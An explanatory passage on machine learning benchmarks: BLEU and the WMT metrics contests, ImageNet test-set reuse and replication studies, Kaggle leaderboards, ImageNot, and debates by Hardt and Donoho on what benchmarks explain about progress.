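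No real system shuffles its output in this way, so the calculation proves only that BLEU could fail. It did fail in the 2005 evaluation, where human judges ranked one of the seven Arabic-to-English entries first and BLEU ranked it sixth. In one sentence, that entry said Iran's foreign minister "will not attend the conference", where the reference had "would boycott". BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. The entry that BLEU ranked second had about as many matches in the same sentence but did not convey that the minister was staying away. The judges gave its translation 3 and 2 for adequacy, and gave 5 and 4 to the translation from the entry they ranked first.

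With all seven entries included, BLEU accounted for only 14 percent of the variation in the adequacy scores. Without one outlier, it accounted for 87 percent. English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced the outlier by choosing among a program's suggested phrases and editing the result. A metric of translation quality should give a better translation a higher score whoever produced it, though a defender of BLEU could fairly object that it was never meant for human editing. The field also hoped that its programs would come to write more like people. BLEU ranked the other six entries well because they were so alike. All were statistical systems of one type, with the same training data.

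In a second experiment, which used no human editors, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared French-to-English translations by Systran, a commercial program built from handwritten rules, with those of two statistical systems. They weakened one statistical system by training it on 1/64 of the data, so that its BLEU score was only a little above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied. The statistical systems had been trained on the same parliamentary proceedings that the test sentences came from, which probably helped them match the reference translations word for word.

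"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" supported using BLEU to follow small changes to one system, compare systems of similar design and tune systems, but not to compare very different approaches. It also suggested that earlier ideas, such as using grammar or working out which sense of a word was meant, might deserve a second look, because researchers had given them up when BLEU scores failed to rise. This limits what the second premise can claim for translation, because BLEU reliably compared only similar methods, while a common task is most valuable when it can show that an unfamiliar method is better.

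### A contest for metrics

The fix came out of WMT, which began as a workshop and is now the Conference on Machine Translation. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) dates its yearly shared task to 2005 and lists a low barrier to entry among its goals, which is why the organizers gave newcomers a working baseline system. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports that 14 teams from 11 institutions took part, ranging from companies to individual graduate students. The organizers scored the entries with BLEU and also had people rate their fluency and adequacy.

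Once a yearly supply of human ratings existed, it could serve to test metrics as well as translation systems. Since 2008 WMT has run a metrics task, which works like this:

1. Teams submit translations of a new test set to the main contest.
2. Human judges rate a sample of those translations.
3. Other teams submit metrics, which score the same translations without access to the ratings.
4. The organizers rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with the judges, both on which system is better overall and on individual segments, usually single sentences.

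This applies the common task framework to the metrics themselves. The organizers treat the judges' ratings as the ground truth and score each metric by how closely it agrees with them. The method doesn't require anyone to define a good translation, as long as people can recognize one.

*Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), whose subtitle begins "Stop Using BLEU", compared metrics in 201 settings that varied the language pair, subject matter and level of detail. BLEU came last of the 13 metrics that use a reference translation, with an average rank of 5.31. MetricX XXL won with 1.20, followed by COMET-22 with 1.32.

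The leading metrics were neural networks trained to predict human ratings, so they relied largely on past judgments instead of reference translations. COMET-22, for example, takes the source sentence, the translation and the reference, and estimates the score a person would give. Much of its training data came from earlier WMT contests, so each year's judging also helped build better metrics. A related metric, COMETKiwi, uses no reference and still ranked far above BLEU.

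The organizers also tested the effect of optimizing translations for a metric. They had one translation model produce 256 versions of each sentence, then chose among them with BLEU and, separately, with each of two learned metrics, COMET and BLEURT. Professional translators marked the errors in the chosen versions. From Chinese to English, the learned metrics chose better translations, with 2.51 error points per segment for BLEURT and 2.87 for COMET, against 3.00 for BLEU. From English to German, BLEU did best with 0.96, followed by COMET with 1.08 and BLEURT with 1.11. The differences are small, but they are a reason for caution, because a metric can be the best at ranking other people's systems and still be no better than BLEU as a target to optimize.

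WMT was a less independent evaluator than the Bureau of Standards had been in speech recognition. Google and Unbabel, a translation company, paid for the 2022 ratings, employed several of the organizers, and had built the two top metrics. Even so, the ranking may well be right. Professional or specially trained raters did the judging, BLEU was already known to perform poorly, and the organizers provided public software so that others could repeat the calculations.

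### Repairing the judges

The metrics task relies on the human ratings being sound, and by 2022 its organizers no longer trusted those from WMT's main contest. Those ratings came from direct assessment, in which a rater, often a crowd worker, gives each translation a single number. This had worked tolerably while the programs were poor. As neural networks improved the output, the remaining errors became easy to miss, and raters began to score professional translations below machine translations. Freitag and colleagues considered these ratings less accurate than some of the metrics the ratings were supposed to test.

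They turned instead to Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a professional translator reads the text in context and marks each error. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyze. Another translator can look at the marked words and dispute the markings, which is an advantage over a single number.

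The organizers argued that the new ratings were better because the experts ranked human translations above machine output and agreed more closely with the automatic metrics. Both reasons are somewhat circular. The ratings were meant to test the metrics, so agreement with the metrics is weak evidence that the ratings are good. And if a failure to put human translators first counts as evidence of faulty judging, it will be hard to recognize a program that really does translate better than a person. That same year, a commercial English-to-German system averaged 0.79 error points, worse than one professional translation (0.64) but better than another (0.91). The averages could not show whether the judges had been right to mark down the weaker professional translation, but the organizers rechecked it and found that it did contain errors.

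### Results from 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the contest included large language models as raters. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic raters on translations in 16 language pairs, including English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai. Language models did best at deciding which of two systems was better overall. Three older metrics that compare the output with a reference translation did best on individual segments. One of them was chrF, which counts matching runs of letters much as BLEU counts matching words. It had been near the bottom in 2022.

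Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and in need of further analysis. The new languages may be part of the explanation, since a metric trained on human ratings has little to learn from in languages with few ratings. The choice of sentences could also have favored metrics that, like chrF, count matching letters. To save effort, the judges rated only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. Either way, the ranking of the metrics depends on the languages and sentences in the test, so a metric that ranks first one year still needs to be checked the next.

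Other researchers designed test sets to expose particular weaknesses in automatic raters. These tests showed that the raters gave credit to fluent text unrelated to the source and had a systematic gender bias. Their scores also matched human judgments poorly in languages with little training data.

People also disagree with one another. For 14 of the language pairs, the organizers collected two human ratings of every translation they judged, so they could score one rater against the other as if the first were a metric. This is a useful baseline, but a metric can beat it simply because its errors are smaller than a second person's or because it shares the first rater's habits. If each rating is the translation's true quality plus random error, equally large for both raters, and the two raters' scores have a correlation of ρ, then a flawless metric would have a correlation of √ρ with either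 of them. When ρ is 0.5, that is 0.71. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, tested language models small enough to run without a large provider and found that, on whole systems, their scores matched human judgments more closely than human annotators matched each other. This is good evidence that the models are consistent, but it doesn't show that they notice errors people overlook.

The 2026 conference, held in Budapest in October, reached a similar verdict on small models. The official findings, as *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites them, are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". The human evaluation had also changed again. WMT (2026) had its judges use a contrastive method, which *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes as rating several translations at once. Seeing them side by side should help a judge hold every system to the same standard. Teams that submitted automatic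 raters saw scores on a public leaderboard, but the organizers computed those scores from a simple baseline program's annotations, only to confirm that the files worked, so teams could not use them to tune their raters toward the human ratings.

### Why the slow check has to continue

Developers now build learned metrics into their translation systems, which typically produce many candidate translations and keep the one that a metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that an automatic ranking may favor such systems, and states that the official ranking, by human judges, will replace it. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a team that had a model compare candidates in a round-robin vote instead of relying on a standard metric. The team reports that the resulting choices agreed much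 better with human judgments. Because people would decide the final ranking, the team had a reason to look for a better proxy for their judgment rather than a way to exploit the existing one.

A yearly check works only if researchers act on it. The main objections to BLEU were in print by 2006 and the metrics task began two years later, yet in 2022 the organizers were still telling researchers to stop using it. BLEU was free, quick and familiar, and a paper that reported it could be compared with hundreds of earlier ones. The same qualities had made the word error rate good at coordinating speech researchers, but in translation they kept a poor metric in use long after better ones existed. Even so, translation improved enormously in those years. BLEU must have been good enough to guide research for much of that time, which fits the view that it could track small changes within one type of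 system.

Human judging is also expensive. The 2025 contest covered 30 language pairs, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and people judged the output for only about half of them. One way to stretch the budget is to combine the two kinds of score. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) takes up an approach called prediction-powered evaluation. In its basic form, a metric m scores all N translations by a system, human judges give scores h to a random sample of n, and the difference on the sample corrects the metric's average:

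$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}m(t_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(t_i)-m(t_i)\big)$$

If the metric gives 10,000 translations an average of 82 out of 100, and the judges score the 200 they read an average of 5 points lower than the metric does, the estimate is 77. The correction removes the error completely if the metric is always 5 points too high. When the error varies from one sentence to the next, the judges must read many more sentences to estimate its average, so the metric saves them little work. The correction also applies only to the system that the judges sampled. If a team tunes its next system to score well on the metric, the gap between the metric's scores and the judges' will probably widen, and only new human ratings can measure by how much.

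## ImageNet: why rankings held up when one test set was reused for years

People mostly agree on what a photograph shows, so image recognition avoided the main difficulty of machine translation. Its problem was that researchers tuned their programs on the same 50,000 photographs for most of the 2010s. When researchers later tested the programs on new photographs, the scores were much lower, but the ranking had hardly changed. The second premise of the argument for common tasks, that scores compare methods reliably, therefore largely held, even though statistics textbooks warn against trusting a test set reused this way.

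### The challenge and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted under English nouns. By 2014 it had about 14 million. The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest from 2010 to 2017, used 1,000 of its categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organizers collected candidates from Flickr and other search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to confirm what each photograph showed. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, reports that there were about 49,000 workers and that 118 of the 1,000 categories are breeds of dog.

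The contest fully met Donoho's definition. Teams trained on public data and sent their answers for a separate set of test photographs to a server. Only the server held the correct labels. Afterwards, the teams met at a workshop to discuss what had worked.

Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of an apple and a strawberry could lose the point because the label happened to be "strawberry". The organizers therefore allowed five guesses per photograph, and counted an error only if all five were wrong:

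$$\text{top-5 error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{j\le 5}\,d(c_{ij},C_i)$$

Here Cᵢ is the label of photograph i, cᵢⱼ is the program's j-th guess, and d is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. The organizers also tried two other measures. One counted only the first guess, and the other penalized confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, so from 2012 the organizers kept only the top-5 error.

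That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, with 60 million adjustable numbers. Its top-5 error was 16.4 percent, while the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner at 25.8. Chance cannot explain a gap of ten points, since the 99.9 percent confidence intervals extend less than half a point on either side of each score. Most teams switched to the same kind of network within a year, and the winning error fell to 11.7 percent in 2013 and 6.7 percent in 2014.

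The 15.3 percent error that histories often give for AlexNet comes from entries that the Toronto team trained with extra ImageNet photographs. The extra data lowered the error by 1.1 percentage points, more than the 0.8-point gap between the second and third teams.

### The guarantee for models chosen in advance

The referee protected the contest, but most published papers developed and tested their models on 50,000 validation photographs that the organizers had released with labels for teams to practice on. In everyday use, then, ImageNet resembled MNIST, with public answers and no referee.

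*Datasets* quotes two textbook warnings against reusing a test set. In 1973 Richard Duda and Peter Hart called it "training on the testing data" when researchers repeatedly refine a program on the same test data. A textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

How much harm can reuse do? It helps to begin with a case where it does almost none. Suppose a researcher settles on a model before anyone has seen its score. Let R be its true error rate and R̂ its error rate on n test photographs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the probability that the two differ by more than ε:

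$$P\big(|\hat R-R|>\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With k models, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, or 2k·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 50,000 photographs, 1,000 models and a δ of 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000), or about 10.6, and ε is 0.0103. So with a probability of at least 95 percent, all thousand scores lie within about one percentage point of their true values. The margin grows slowly with the number of models, from 0.6 points for one model to 1.3 points for a million.

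### What changes once researchers see the scores

The guarantee fails if the researcher chooses models after seeing earlier scores. Hardt's paper *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that the classical bounds require the model to be independent of the test data. In hill climbing, the practice that defenders of common tasks value most, a researcher makes a change and keeps it if the score rises, so the test photographs influence the model.

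The possible damage is much larger because the guarantee has to cover every model the researcher might have built. A score on 50,000 photographs can take 50,001 values, and the researcher may respond to each value with a different next model. After a thousand scores there are up to 50,001¹⁰⁰⁰ possible histories. Taking the logarithm of that number turns the exponent into a factor of 1,000. The worst-case error is then of order

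$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000}{50{,}000}}\approx 0.14$$

or about 14 percentage points, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. An error of that size would be larger than AlexNet's lead over the runner-up.

A simple trick shows how such an error can arise. Suppose someone has to tell cats from dogs and, without looking at the photographs, submits 1,000 files of random answers. By chance, some files score slightly above 50 percent and others slightly below. The person reverses every answer in the low-scoring files, then combines all the files by taking the most common answer for each photograph. Each file is now right very slightly more than half the time on the test set, and combining them adds up these small advantages. The combined file should score about 54.5 percent on the test set but only 50 percent on new photographs. No honest researcher does this, but one who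 keeps every change that raises the score may be doing something similar without noticing.

Statisticians had proposed remedies, such as making researchers commit to their analysis in advance. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) considered this too restrictive for most work and instead offered an algorithm that controls what researchers learn from the held-out data each time they ask for a result. But the algorithm only works if someone keeps the held-out data private, and the labels of ImageNet's validation photographs were already public.

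### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set to check for damage from reuse. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the original instructions, and selected 10,000 photographs. They then tested dozens of published models, from AlexNet to the best available at the time. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of tiny images in ten categories.

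On ImageNet, accuracy counting only a model's first guess fell by 11 to 14 points. The model that scored best on the original photographs fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent on the new ones, and AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0. The best model's drop in top-5 accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress.

The order of the models barely changed, though, and a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

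$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2$$

By this formula, a model that scored 60 percent on the old photographs would get about 46 percent on the new ones, and a model that scored 80 percent would get about 69. The gap between them would grow from 20 points to about 22.

Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into three parts. Random variation in the sample of new photographs could account for only about one point. The rest had to come from adaptation to the old test set or from a difference between the two sets of photographs. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. If adaptation were the main cause, they should have lost more, since they came after years of additional tuning on the same photographs. The pattern was clearer on CIFAR-10, where each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of 1.7 points on the new one.

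A further experiment showed how easily a small difference in the photographs could have caused the fall in accuracy. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of the workers had picked each photograph as an example of its category. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and checked all three by hand to remove wrong labels.

| Choice of photographs | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
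|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked per category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by 14 percentage points depending on how obvious the photographs were, about as much as it varied among all the tested neural networks that were better than AlexNet. An accuracy of 80 percent therefore means little unless the reader knows exactly which photographs were used.

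This is strong evidence against the kind of adaptation that would have made later progress an illusion, but as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it can't rule out a milder kind. If tuning on the test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the rankings would have held and the new scores would look much as they do. Settling the question would require photographs from exactly the same source as the old ones, set aside at the time and never used.

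### 120 contests on Kaggle

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, had been running something close to that experiment for years. Like Netflix, it divides each test set into a public part for the leaderboard and a private part that decides the winner, and it hides the private scores until the contest ends. Because Kaggle normally splits the data at random, a model that scores much better on the public part than on the private part has probably adapted to the public part.

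In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of adaptation. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where it was most likely to appear, the effect was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy.

One of the contests, on recognizing spoken commands, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples. With more submissions than examples, the worst-case formula allows an error above 100 percent, so it gives no useful guarantee. Yet public and private scores differed by only about a point among the best entries, and the private scores tended to be higher. The submissions came from many teams, so no single person had seen all the feedback, but the scores still agreed far more closely than the worst case allows.

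In one of the exceptions, the split had not been random. Another contest used brain recordings from only seven people, so its roughly 4,000 test examples were far from independent. Three more had between 90 and 209 test examples on one side of the split. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, though they base this only on contests scored by accuracy.

Unlike ImageNet researchers, Kaggle's contestants did have a financial motive to avoid overfitting to the public test data, because they knew that a hidden test would decide the prize. The study also compared scores, not changes in rank, because many entries are so close together that chance alone can reorder them.

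### ImageNot

Neither study rules out the possibility that a field working on one dataset for a decade might develop methods that suit only that kind of data, even if nobody overfits the test photographs. Earlier checks, including ImageNet variants built to test robustness, had mostly reused ImageNet's categories or models already trained on its photographs.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could, while keeping the same number of categories and about as many training examples in each. They chose 1,000 nouns that don't appear in ImageNet, then used a language model to select pictures from a huge collection of web images whose captions were close to each noun's definition. No person checked the labels, so many were wrong. The two datasets look so different that a program could identify which one a picture came from 97 percent of the time.

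They then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s, from scratch on ImageNot. Because they knew how these designs ranked on ImageNet and might hope to see the same order, they set the tuning rules in advance and gave every design the same budget.

All nine models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy was far lower, from about 40 percent for AlexNet to about 60 for the best model, compared with 57 and 85 on ImageNet. But when Salaudeen and Hardt divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's, the results for the two datasets lay almost exactly on a line with a slope of 1.01. If the field had adopted ImageNot as its main benchmark in 2012, it would probably have recognized the same designs as improvements.

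This result is striking, but it has two limits. First, nine milestones spread over a decade are easier to rank than the top nine entries in a single year's contest, and Salaudeen and Hardt note that their method can't reliably separate models with nearly equal scores. Second, researchers developed all nine designs while ImageNet was the standard, so although ImageNot would have ranked them correctly, we can't tell from the experiment which other designs people might have invented under a different standard.

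### Why reuse did so little harm

Recht and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that researchers try only a narrow range of models. The worst-case formula allows for anything, including the random files in the voting trick, but researchers train similar networks by similar methods on the same photographs. Such models tend to make the same mistakes. The convolutional networks they tested on CIFAR-10, for instance, shared many errors. Testing a thousand similar models therefore leaves far fewer chances for a misleading result than testing a thousand unrelated ones.

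Similarity between models also makes comparisons more precise. Two models' scores differ only because of the photographs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 5,000 such photographs among 50,000, chance typically shifts the difference between the scores by about 0.14 percentage points. If the models were each wrong on a quarter of the photographs and their mistakes were unrelated, the typical shift would be about 0.27 points.

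Their second explanation comes from the Ladder, an algorithm that Avrim Blum and Hardt designed to protect leaderboards. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is one percentage point, the leaderboard can show at most 100 improvements, however many models people submit, so a guarantee has to cover far fewer possible histories. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder accurately measures the best model so far.

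*Datasets* argues that scientific publishing works in a similar way to the Ladder, though nobody ran the Ladder on ImageNet. Researchers usually publish a model only if it clearly beats the best earlier one, so nobody else sees the many small failures. This seems right about what laboratories learn from each other, but researchers inside each laboratory could still see every score they computed on the public photographs.

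The experiments with new ImageNet photographs don't favor either explanation. The Kaggle results suggest that a Ladder isn't necessary, since contestants saw all their public scores and still overfit the test sets very little. The results are also some evidence that similarity between models isn't the whole explanation, because contestants used many kinds of model. But Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many contestants built on the same few software libraries, which would make their models more alike than they seem. Researchers have better evidence that the test sets held up under heavy reuse than they have for any explanation of why.

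### Rankings instead of scores

Hardt concludes from this work that a benchmark's main scientific product is a ranking of models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers ignored the statisticians' advice and succeeded anyway. He accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that scores give a misleading picture of what models can do, but he thinks a ranking can be right even when every score in it is wrong. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) develops the argument.

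A simple model by Recht and colleagues, which they present only as an illustration, shows how this can happen. Give each photograph a difficulty and each program a skill s, and suppose that a program is more likely to be right the more its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

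where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ to be 1 and μ to be 0. A program with a skill of 1 then gets 76 percent and one with a skill of 1.5 gets 86. On harder photographs, with a μ of 0.5, they get 64 and 76 percent. Both scores fall, but the more skillful program still wins, and it would win on any other set of photographs too.

Wrong labels can be similarly harmless to a ranking if they are random. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong and no program's answer matches a wrong label. A program that is truly right 80 percent of the time will score 64 percent, and one that is right 70 percent of the time will score 56 percent. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary from Hardt's group at the institute, reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to compare programs is to collect a single label for each example. This is presumably because the money saved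 pays for more examples.

In machine translation, BLEU's errors depended on the type of system, so it ranked systems incorrectly. Hardt's conclusion therefore holds only if whatever distorts the scores affects all competitors in roughly the same way, as it did on ImageNet but not in translation.

ImageNet itself came closer to failing that condition as models improved. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that about 20 percent of its images have several plausible labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) scored models against new labels collected from people. The old and new scores rose closely together for the less accurate half of the models, but less closely for the better ones. Several of the best models agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Past that point, a model could raise its ImageNet score by learning the quirks of the original labeling.

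Rankings of models with similar scores were never reliable. The model that ranked first on the old ImageNet photographs came third on the new ones, and the fourth-ranked model moved up to first, but the two models' new scores were identical to a tenth of a point. *Datasets* adds that researchers rarely run the statistical tests needed to show that one model really beats another.

The most serious counterevidence comes from other kinds of images. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) further trained 19 ImageNet models on six datasets built for practical purposes, such as detecting eye disease or identifying animals photographed by automatic cameras. Among models with more than 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, ten more points of ImageNet accuracy brought less than half a point on four of the six datasets. The gain was about one point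 on the animal photographs and about three on images of proteins in cells.

The models still had room to improve on the eye disease data, which came from a Kaggle contest whose winners did better. Fang and colleagues found that varying the colors and angles of the training images helped, while switching to a newer design did not. Their result is hard to explain if models differ only along a single scale of skill. Despite its differences from ImageNet, ImageNot also consists of pictures from the web, as do most of the datasets on which earlier studies had found ImageNet's rankings to hold. The safest reading is that ImageNet ranked methods reliably for web pictures, but only some of the time for other kinds. Ludwig Schmidt worked on the study by Fang and colleagues as well as the two more reassuring ones from 2019, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups of researchers.

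### Language models

Hardt himself doubts that stable rankings will survive the move to language models, and his essay gives three reasons.

The first concerns training data. ImageNet's entrants normally used the same photographs, and when the 2014 contest allowed outside data, the organizers ranked those entries separately. Language models are trained on vast amounts of web text, and outsiders usually can't tell what text was used for a given model. It may include the test questions, a problem called contamination. A referee can prevent that by keeping new questions secret. But a model may also have been trained on many similar questions, and secrecy doesn't prevent that. Hardt compares this to a weaker student beating a stronger one by cramming for the exam. AlexNet's 1.1-point gain from extra photographs was a small case of the same effect, though everyone knew the source of that gain.

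His remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task before testing it, so that all of them are equally well prepared. This restores something like ImageNet's conditions without training each model from scratch. But the test then measures how good a model could become at the task after this training, while a customer may want to know how good it is now.

The second reason is that benchmarks for language models often combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt treats this as an election in which each task votes on the models, and elections have well-known paradoxes. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average rank over five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads. Then someone adds model C, which is worse than both on the first three tasks and falls between them on the last two:

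| Model | Ranks before C | Average | Ranks after C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| C | – | – | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C is the weakest of the three. Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this reversal, but tasks with widely varying scores would then count for more than tasks with similar scores. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders. The ranking becomes more sensitive to such irrelevant changes as the tasks become more varied. This is awkward because people combine tasks to cover a wide variety of abilities.

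The third reason is that people are running out of ways to check the answers of models that know more than they do. Researchers increasingly use one language model to judge another, and such judges favor their own answers. A sample of human judgments can correct this bias, and translation researchers use similar methods to reduce the amount of human annotation they need. But Hardt describes a limit. When the model being evaluated is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would. A team that needs 1,000 expert judgments to compare two leading models would therefore still need at least 500, however many answers the automatic judge has scored.

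## How much progress shared benchmarks explain, and what they crowd out

Hardly anyone disputes that machine learning advanced while its researchers competed on benchmarks. Hardt calls the success of benchmarks as a driver of progress undeniable and describes ImageNet as inseparable from the rise of neural networks in the 2010s. But if the two are inseparable, it is hard to show that shared tasks caused the progress. Over the same years, computers became far more powerful, the internet supplied enormous collections of text and pictures, and technology companies began to spend billions of dollars on AI research. Any of these might explain most of the progress.

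The choice of examples may also make benchmarks look more effective than they are. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, writes that researchers have held thousands of challenges with millions of entries. Histories of the field discuss perhaps a dozen, nearly all of them successes. These famous cases would look just as impressive even if most of the other challenges had produced no progress.

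### Donoho's three ingredients

Donoho's newer essay, published in a journal in 2024 alongside 16 replies, attributes progress to more factors than his 2017 essay did. It credits shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun, and competitive challenges, a combination he calls "frictionless reproducibility". This combination lets a researcher who hears of a new result rerun the experiment within minutes, change one part, and see whether the score improves.

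According to Donoho, a field that lacks one of the three gets stuck in a particular way:

| Missing ingredient | What researchers lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | A defined task | Exploratory data analysis |
| Shared code | A way to build on other teams' programs | The Netflix Prize, DARPA's biometric contests |
| Shared data | A common dataset | Clinical research on patients |

This claim is better than the old one because it predicts that fields with all three ingredients should advance faster than fields with two. Donoho says they do, but he doesn't measure how fast any field advanced, and some of his own examples suggest the opposite. He says teams in biometrics contests, which involve recognizing people by their faces, fingerprints or irises, could not build on each other's code. Yet he credits challenges with taking programs for these tasks from poor to human-level performance.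 The protein structure contest CASP had all three ingredients by his account, but its predictions improved only gradually for most of three decades.

Donoho's account fits the companies that build the strongest language models less well. He complains that most of them share neither data nor models, which should have slowed them down if he is right. He says they were lucky that building ever-larger models with ever more computing power worked, and he expected open research to catch up. The companies are still ahead, so sharing can't be necessary for fast progress inside an organization that can afford its own data and computers. But these companies did start from methods that other researchers had published.

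Donoho also doubts that the particular method mattered much. In his view, if AlexNet had never entered the 2012 ImageNet contest, researchers would have found another method and improved it in the same way. He points out that challenges had already produced large gains with several older technologies. That is reasonable evidence that benchmarks can help many kinds of method, but computers were also getting faster in those decades, which may explain some of the gains.

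### Cases that separate the causes

An ideal experiment would randomly assign benchmarks to some fields and compare those fields with the rest decades later. Nobody will run it, but in a few historical cases a benchmark stayed in place while something else changed.

Shared benchmarks alone do not explain the progress in computer vision. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a sociological history of AI research, points out that AlexNet was nearly identical in design to LeNet, which Yann LeCun built in 1989. LeNet had about 10,000 adjustable numbers, and AlexNet had 6,000 times as many. Vision researchers had been competing on a shared benchmark, MNIST, since the 1990s. Before AlexNet, they still lacked a labeled dataset as large as ImageNet, and they had not yet learned to train networks on graphics processors, chips made for video games that sped up training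 enormously.

A benchmark alone was clearly not enough. But ImageNet supplied the training data as well as the test, and the contest results led the rest of the field to change methods, so we can't tell from this case what faster computers would have achieved without ImageNet.

CASP separates the causes a little better because the contest began in 1994, years before DeepMind entered it with deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and what Donoho calls "overwhelming computational resources". DeepMind's second entry effectively solved the task. The contest had not changed much, so the new method and the computing power must explain most of the jump. But CASP gave DeepMind a problem to work on and a way to prove its success. Koch and Peterson quote the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who thought the problem suited DeepMind because the objectives and metrics were already clear, which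 he considered rare in science.

Other benchmarks produced little progress. Highleyman's project on handwritten characters stalled for lack of computing power, but it did expose a weak result. Orr and Kang (2024) report in *AI as a Sport* that one method, whose inventors had claimed 78.4 percent accuracy on hand-printed characters, reached only 19.6 percent when Highleyman and a colleague repeated it on the shared data.

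In 2017 social scientists organized the Fragile Families Challenge, in which teams tried to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out. Koch and Peterson report that the machine learning models of the time could not handle such sparse data. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes a similar disappointment in a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). She recalls a graph of "certified robustness", a guarantee that small changes to an input cannot alter a program's answer, which showed little improvement over seven or eight years on standard datasets such as ImageNet and MNIST. This is one person's memory of a talk, but the field has had plenty of benchmarks and plenty of effort.

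Research can also advance quickly without a leaderboard. Donoho's own example is the vaccines against COVID-19. Virologists posted the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, other laboratories analyzed it with shared software, and hundreds of millions of people had been vaccinated about a year later. Nobody held a contest to predict the best vaccine, but the clinical trials were a strict test with an agreed measure of success. The example is therefore stronger evidence against the need for open competition than against the need for measurement.

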